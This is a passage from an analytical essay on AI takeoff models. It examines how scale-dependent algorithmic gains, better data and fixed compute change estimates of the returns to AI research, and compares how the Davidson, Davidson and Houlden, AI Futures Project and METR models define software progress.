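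The second change that matters more at scale is a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla team showed that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Using Chinchilla's scaling formula, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the two recipes are about equally good at 10^20 FLOP, but that the older one wastes most of the compute by 10^23 FLOP.

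To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. A later revision of the paper halved the total but did not change the pattern.

| | 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's measured advantage, small to larger runs | 6.3 to 26 | 7.9 to 29 |
| LSTM to transformer, extrapolated to 2023 | 725 | 352 |
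| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total gain | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Factor per year, 2012–2023 | 2.23 | 2.1 |
| Share of the gain from the first two changes | 89% | 88% |

The shares use logarithms. At 2025 budgets of around 10^23 FLOP, the total in the first version rises to 21,400.

### When bigger budgets look like better software

A single software multiplier can't describe a gain like this, because the multiplier depends on how much compute the developer uses. If the gain grows as a power of compute, C^γ, then

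S ∝ C^γ, and so E = C × S ∝ C^(1+γ)

The two measured points in the 2025 version give a value for γ (gamma):

γ = ln(26 / 6.3) / ln(30) = 0.42

According to a figure Gundlach and colleagues cite, the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. With γ at 0.42, that growth alone raises S by a factor of 4.1^0.42, or 1.8, a year, and effective compute by a factor of 7.4. A modeller who divided 7.4 by 4.1 would conclude that software doubles every 14 months, even if nobody had improved the software.

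This is an illustration rather than an estimate, since the line is drawn through two points from very small models. The curves in the revised version imply a γ of 0.39. The reviewer of Davidson's report relied on speech experiments by Droppo and Elibol, which imply a γ of only 0.18.

Takeoff models usually attribute all growth in S to research. If part of it comes from larger budgets, the growth rate has two terms:

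g_S = g_A + γ g_C

where g_A is the progress that research would produce at a fixed amount of compute, and g_C is the growth of training compute. As long as compute keeps growing at its old rate, confusing the two does little harm, because the model gets the right total for the wrong reason. If compute stops growing, the second term disappears, and the returns to research, r, should be based on g_A alone. The table shows how far r would fall if Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.83 times a year contained the whole effect.

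| γ | Apparent progress from compute growth | Progress left for research | r is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1.29× a year | 2.19× a year | 0.76 |
| 0.39 | 1.73× | 1.63× | 0.47 |
| 0.42 | 1.80× | 1.57× | 0.43 |

The rate may not contain the whole effect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* imagines a world that switches to transformers in 2018 and then only scales them up, and argues that Ho and colleagues' method would find continuing progress there. A commenter doubted this, arguing that if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, this should be visible in the data. The commenter is right in principle, because a fixed-capability rate tracks the compute needed for an old result, and training a bigger model doesn't reduce that compute. But later models in the data also tended to use more compute, and Ho and colleagues' preferred model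 assumed that gains were the same at every scale. The table is therefore best read as showing the largest correction that each γ could justify.

The correction also shouldn't apply to newer, higher rates. Scher, for example, compared models from 2023 to 2025, which are essentially all transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't have inflated those results. Gundlach and colleagues similarly show that the measured rate depends on the baseline. In the 2025 version of their paper, a series of ever larger transformers improves 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

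However, the gains from more recent inventions could also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts designs with a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, but their estimates of its size differ widely. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

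### Progress on a fixed budget

For a software intelligence explosion, what matters is how fast software would have improved if training compute had never grown. Forethought estimates this from the 2025 figures. Between 2017 and 2025, software improved 21,400-fold for developers whose training compute followed the trend, but only 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Fixed compute therefore lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. That would roughly halve r, which is close to the factor of 9/16 that Davidson and Houlden chose for other reasons. Lifland raised the rate of improvement from 4 to 6.3 times a year to allow for gains that grow with scale, so his increase doesn't belong in a model with fixed compute.

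Even the 13-month figure depends on the one-time switch to transformers, which produced nearly all of the 155-fold gain. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted together gave a gain of about 2.6-fold, or only 13 percent a year over eight years.

But they left out better data, for which they had only rough estimates from other studies. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data explain most of the gains. Millidge contrasts Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions, with Meta's Llama 2, trained mostly on random web pages. Loss on ordinary web text would miss much of this difference, because the newer data are designed to improve performance on useful tasks.

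*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, measured the effect directly. The researchers trained small models on combinations of public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and improvements in model design had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Together, they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so these gains overlap as well.

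A second check comes from nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but cost about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better use of the chips (2.5-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold) and better data (8-fold). Together, the last two would give a 40-fold saving, or about 1.7-fold a year over seven years.

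Both comparisons start from transformers and stay at small scale, so neither includes the switch from LSTMs or the benefit of growing compute budgets. They suggest that software on a fixed compute budget has improved by a factor of perhaps 1.6 to 1.7 a year. That is well below the usual figure of about 3, but far above 13 percent. The estimate also leaves out reasoning training, the largest recent source of progress.

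Gains from better data may shrink as models grow. Careful filtering of training text helps a small model a lot because the model has little capacity. A large model can absorb mediocre text without much harm, and filtering may leave it with too little to learn from. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became counterproductive with enough compute. For that kind of improvement, γ would be negative, and estimates from small experiments would be too high for a leading company.

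### Tying software to experiment compute

In their 2025 paper on time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues connect software progress to compute by another route. They keep the single multiplier but assume that experiment compute is the only research input. In steady growth, the research equation then gives

growth rate of software = (λ/β) × growth rate of experiment compute

They also assume that training and experiment compute grow together, so if the growth rate of compute halves, software progress and the growth of time horizons halve too. Software progress would then slow from their estimate of about 3.5 times a year to 1.9 times a year. If compute stopped growing, software would still improve, but more and more slowly. Using OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028, they forecast that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, four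 years later than the simple trend implies.

To test the model, they compared time horizons with training compute in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The scaling lines were roughly straight, with similar slopes. This result is compatible with the LSTM experiments because both families are transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements to transformers left the slope almost unchanged. Two families are too few for a conclusive test.

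The two mechanisms have different consequences for a company with a fixed stock of chips. If a shortage of experiments limits progress, AI researchers might overcome it by designing better ones. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of their model in which labour also contributes, so a company could keep improving its software by adding AI researchers while its compute stayed flat. But if past gains came from larger training runs, better experiments would not reproduce them, and the researchers would have to find new algorithms that work better at their current scale.

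### How strong is the bottleneck?

The LSTM result depends on a very long extrapolation. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so applying the results at 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude. In the revised paper, the total gain over 11 years ranges from 485 to 35,860 times, or 1.8 to 2.6 times a year, depending on the assumptions behind the extrapolation.

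The slope for LSTMs may also be too shallow. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap. In one of their tests, turning off dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting, lowered an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Some earlier studies found that changing a model's design made little difference to its slope.

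Another objection is that the paper tested only a handful of inventions. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* listed many more from recent Chinese models, including Muon, an optimizer they considered worth about a factor of two. One of the paper's authors replied that these inventions came after the period the paper was meant to explain. That is a fair defence of its account of past progress, but it limits how far the findings apply to current research.

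Progress in 2025 is harder to explain by scale. Ho notes that capabilities improved that year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause. But reinforcement learning used far more compute in 2025 than before, which weakens this evidence. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because a model learns from its successes and so must already succeed sometimes. Forethought cites work in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones. However, today's models are already large enough for reinforcement learning to work, and a company would still have models that large if its stock of chips stopped growing.

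AI researchers might also find improvements that need no added scale. These could be many small gains that work at any size, or a few large ones that work at the size companies have already reached. Ho suspects both are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them. Data may be the most promising place to look. *pretraining progress is mostly data* cites Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past dataset improvements are the kind that automated researchers could find by trying them out.

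Forethought gives another reason why past progress may be a poor guide in either direction. If each new scale makes different algorithms worthwhile, an explosion that began when training runs used 10^32 FLOP might draw on many ideas that are useless at 10^27. Good ideas would also be easier to recognise in larger runs, because they would outperform a well-tuned older method by more. So the evidence that lowers estimates of r for a company stuck at today's scale is little help in estimating r at a much larger one. Ho thinks compute bottlenecks will probably be strong, but still gives roughly a 15 percent chance that automating AI research would produce five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

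## One measured rate put through each model

Takeoff modellers would reach different conclusions from the same measurement of software progress, because they define software differently and make different assumptions about what produces it. For example, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) counts better software as extra compute, while *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* counts it as extra AI workers. The table compares the main models, including the simplified version of the AI Futures Model that METR published in February 2026.

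| Model | Unit of software | Research input | What S multiplies | Post-training in the rate used? | New training run needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | FLOP with 2020 algorithms | People, AI systems, experiment compute | Training and runtime compute | No | No |
| *GATE* | FLOP with 2025 algorithms | Dollars | Training and runtime compute | No | Not in the software equation |
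| Epoch AI's returns estimates | Mostly training efficiency | Authors, papers, or staff and compute | Research work per chip, by assumption | No | No |
| Davidson and Houlden | Parallel copies | AI labour, with experiment compute fixed | Research labour | Yes | Only in a variant |
| AI 2027 | Months at the 2024 rate, or years of human-only work | Research labour | No explicit S | Implicitly | No separate delay |
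| AI Futures Project, from December 2025 | Training FLOP with present-day methods | Coding labour, experiment compute, research taste | Training compute | If it improves performance | Since August 2026 |
| METR's simpler model | Efficiency multiplier | Human labour and compute | Training and runtime compute | Not separated out | No |

### Three growth rates, several returns

Suppose that each year software improves 3-fold, the number of researchers grows 1.5-fold and experiment compute grows 4.5-fold. In natural logarithms, these growth rates are 1.10, 0.41 and 1.50.

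If researchers are the only input, then

r = 1.10 / 0.41 = 2.7

If researchers and experiment compute matter equally, then

r = 1.10 / (0.5 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 1.50) = 1.15

The second figure applies when both inputs grow. If the stock of chips is fixed, only labour can grow, which halves the return to 0.58. The same three growth rates can therefore give an r far above the threshold for accelerating progress or well below it.

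Suppose AI takes over the research, its labour grows in proportion to software, and λ is 0.6. In the labour-only case, the eleventh doubling of software then takes about a fourteenth as long as the first, but with equal weights it takes nearly five times as long.

The 3-fold rate is uncertain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by nearly a factor of 10, so the next table repeats the calculation with software improving 10-fold a year and the same growth in inputs as before. "Labour's part" is the return that remains when compute stops growing.

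| Weight on labour | r at 3× a year | Labour's part | r at 10× a year | Labour's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| One half | 1.15 | 0.58 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| One third (as in Ho and Whitfill) | 0.97 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.235 (middle of METR's range) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 1.8 | 0.43 |
| None | 0.73 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

At 3-fold yearly progress, labour's part exceeds 1 only if labour has more than 68 percent of the weight. At 10-fold, 44 percent is enough. The choice of efficiency rate therefore matters a great deal if labour and compute have equal weight, because labour's part then exceeds 1 at 10-fold but not at 3-fold. It matters much less if labour has nearly all the weight, or a weight in METR's range of 12 to 35 percent, because in those cases labour's part stays on the same side of 1 at both rates.

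Every row fits the past equally well because each reproduces the growth it started from. The rows differ only when compute stops growing. This may be why the weight on labour looks unimportant in some forecasts. METR found that changing the weight had only a modest effect on when AI would automate nearly all AI research, because labour and compute both keep growing quickly in the model it used. That result doesn't show that the weight is unimportant when the stock of chips is fixed.

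The weight could also change. Eli Lifland, explaining his forecasts for the AI Futures Project, suggests that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs less experiment compute. A weight calculated from past budgets would then understate what labour can do.

How a modeller counts experiments matters as much as the weight. If the number of useful experiments hasn't grown, labour is the only input that has, and its part goes back up to 2.7 even with equal weights.

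### A new unit for the same software

Davidson and Houlden treat one doubling of training efficiency as worth two doublings of parallel copies. Software whose training efficiency triples each year therefore improves 9-fold a year when measured in copies, and its doubling time falls from 7.6 months to 3.8. With equal weights on labour and compute, labour's part of r rises from 0.58 to 1.15, so the change of unit appears to turn a slowdown into an acceleration.

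What has really changed is an assumption about the feedback loop. The threshold of 1 applies when each doubling of software produces one doubling of research labour. More generally, let h be the number of doublings of research labour that one doubling of software produces on fixed chips, so that labour is proportional to S^h. Software progress then accelerates if

h × (labour's part of r) > 1

When software progress is measured in copies, h is 1 by definition and labour's part is 1.15. When it is measured in training efficiency, labour's part is 0.58 and h is 2, so their product is also 1.15. A modeller who measures training efficiency but leaves h at 1 gets 0.58, and so disagrees with Davidson and Houlden about how useful a better-trained AI researcher is.

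The same rule applies to any change of unit. If the new unit is S^q, software grows q times as fast and r is q times as high, but each doubling produces 1/q as many doublings of labour, so the product stays the same.

The requirements also have to change with the unit. If better training software has to supply all 4 OOMs between Davidson's requirements for 20 percent and 100 percent of cognitive tasks, it has to supply 8 OOMs when the modeller counts copies. It also gains those OOMs at twice the rate.

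If training compute (C) grows 4.5-fold a year and training efficiency (S) grows 3-fold, effective compute (E = C × S) grows 13.5-fold. If S is measured in copies instead, it grows 9-fold, and the formula should be E = C × √S. A modeller who converts S to copies but keeps E = C × S mistakenly gets 40.5-fold growth in effective compute.

### What a training gain does for researchers

The value of h also depends on what S is assumed to multiply. If S multiplies runtime compute in full, h is 1, and if only the square root of S does, h is ½. If S doesn't multiply runtime compute at all, h is 0 unless better training helps researchers in some other way. The table gives h times labour's part of r, with software measured in training efficiency, so progress accelerates where this product is above 1.

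| Effect on research labour | h | 3×, labour only | 3×, equal weights | 10×, labour only | 10×, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square root | ½ | 1.4 | 0.29 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| In full | 1 | 2.7 | 0.58 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| Davidson and Houlden's exchange rate | 2 | 5.4 | 1.15 | 11 | 2.4 |

With labour as the only input, any of the three positive values of h is enough to pass the threshold. With equal weights on the inputs, the 3-fold rate passes it only with the full exchange rate, which includes the benefit of more capable researchers. The 10-fold rate passes if runtime compute is multiplied by S, but not if it is multiplied by the square root of S.

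The top row describes AI researchers who never become more numerous or capable. Software would still improve, but each doubling would take longer than the last. In the AI Futures Model, S multiplies only training compute, but the model doesn't belong in that row because better training gives its AI systems better taste and makes them more productive coders.

METR's simpler model assumes that training and runtime efficiency improve at the same rate, but the runtime gain has no effect on research because the tasks that AI can't do are left to people and always limit how fast research goes. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive.

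With three quarters of tasks automated, that is a factor of 4, however many AI systems are running. In Davidson's model, the same degree of automation raises output between 4-fold and about 60-fold before accounting for other bottlenecks, and more efficient AI systems move the figure towards the top of that range. The effect of S on runtime compute therefore matters in Davidson's model even before full automation, whereas it never matters in the other model.

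### Each model's own recipe

The modellers also make their own adjustments, which give the following returns when applied to the three growth rates in the illustration. Each return has a threshold of 1, but the returns cover different feedback loops.

| Recipe | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: divide by growth in researchers, then halve | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Davidson and Houlden: convert to copies, then adjust | 2.3 | 3.4 |
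| Ho and Whitfill: weight labour at one third, fix compute | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| AI Futures Project: research taste alone | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Davidson's result at the 3-fold rate is close to the 1.25 he used in 2023. Software grows about twice as fast in the illustration as in his data, but so does the number of researchers, so the ratio of their growth rates barely changes. Updating his software rate without updating his research input would make the returns appear to double.

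The second row applies Davidson and Houlden's five adjustments to the starting value of 2.7, taking the last as a 30 percent cut. The 10-fold column leaves out the 1.45 factor for post-training, on the assumption that the higher rate already includes it.

With these inputs, the factor of 0.75 for experiment compute can change this row's result more than any other step in the recipe. If all of the 4.5-fold growth in experiment compute counted as a research input, with the same weight as labour, the factor would be 0.21 and the final returns would be 0.66 and 0.95.

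The calculation for the last row uses Lifland's December settings, weights coding labour and experiment compute equally, and assumes training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Research effort then grows about 1.8-fold a year. Raising the software rate from 3-fold to 10-fold increases the return by less than 50%, because the higher rate also lowers m.

In *GATE* and METR's simpler model, the measured rate sets only the starting speed. *GATE* takes its return from studies of other software, so the return is 0.44 at either rate. METR's model starts software growth at 5-fold a year and separately draws β from a range of 0.3 to 1.

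That separation allows inconsistent combinations of growth rate and β. In METR's model, research labour doubles and compute grows 2.6-fold each year. With the other settings at the middle of their ranges, steady 5-fold software growth would imply a β of about 0.5. A simulation that draws a β of 0.9 starts with software growing faster than its equation could have sustained on those inputs. This may be harmless for a rough forecast, but a modeller who changes the rate to 3-fold or 10-fold should reconsider β as well.

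AI 2027's takeoff forecast uses no efficiency rate, so neither the 3-fold nor the 10-fold rate would change its returns.

### Which differences are only labels

Changing the base year is only a relabelling. Measuring in 2025-FLOP instead of 2020-FLOP divides S by a constant, which changes the constant a in the research equation and every compute requirement, but not r or h. Displaying effective compute as an ECI score is also a relabelling, as long as the conversion between the two stays fixed. Counting in copies is one too, if the modeller converts h and the requirements along with r.

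Davidson's halving of r is a prediction that research will achieve less, and it makes his model slower. It isn't just a change of unit, from progress on image classification to progress towards AGI, because he keeps the feedback at full strength and doesn't shrink the requirement for AGI to match.

Whether to count reinforcement learning as software or as compute is harder to classify, and so is how much weight to give labour, because either choice can leave effective compute the same in every past year and still change what the model predicts for a fixed stock of chips.

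The choice of formula for combining labour and compute matters only when one far outgrows the other. METR's model multiplies the two, each raised to a fixed power, while the AI Futures Model treats them as slight complements. With equal weights and a square-root penalty for parallel work, a hundredfold increase in coding labour raises the output of experiments 3.2-fold under METR's formula and 2.9-fold under the AI Futures Model's. A millionfold increase raises it 32-fold and 13-fold, respectively. METR reports that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period it simulates, so the choice has little effect there, but a software explosion could push the ratio far outside that range.

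In Davidson and Houlden's variant, retraining slows the acceleration, but a return above 1 still produces it. At the illustration's return of 2.3, each doubling would take 90 percent as long as the last instead of 89 percent.
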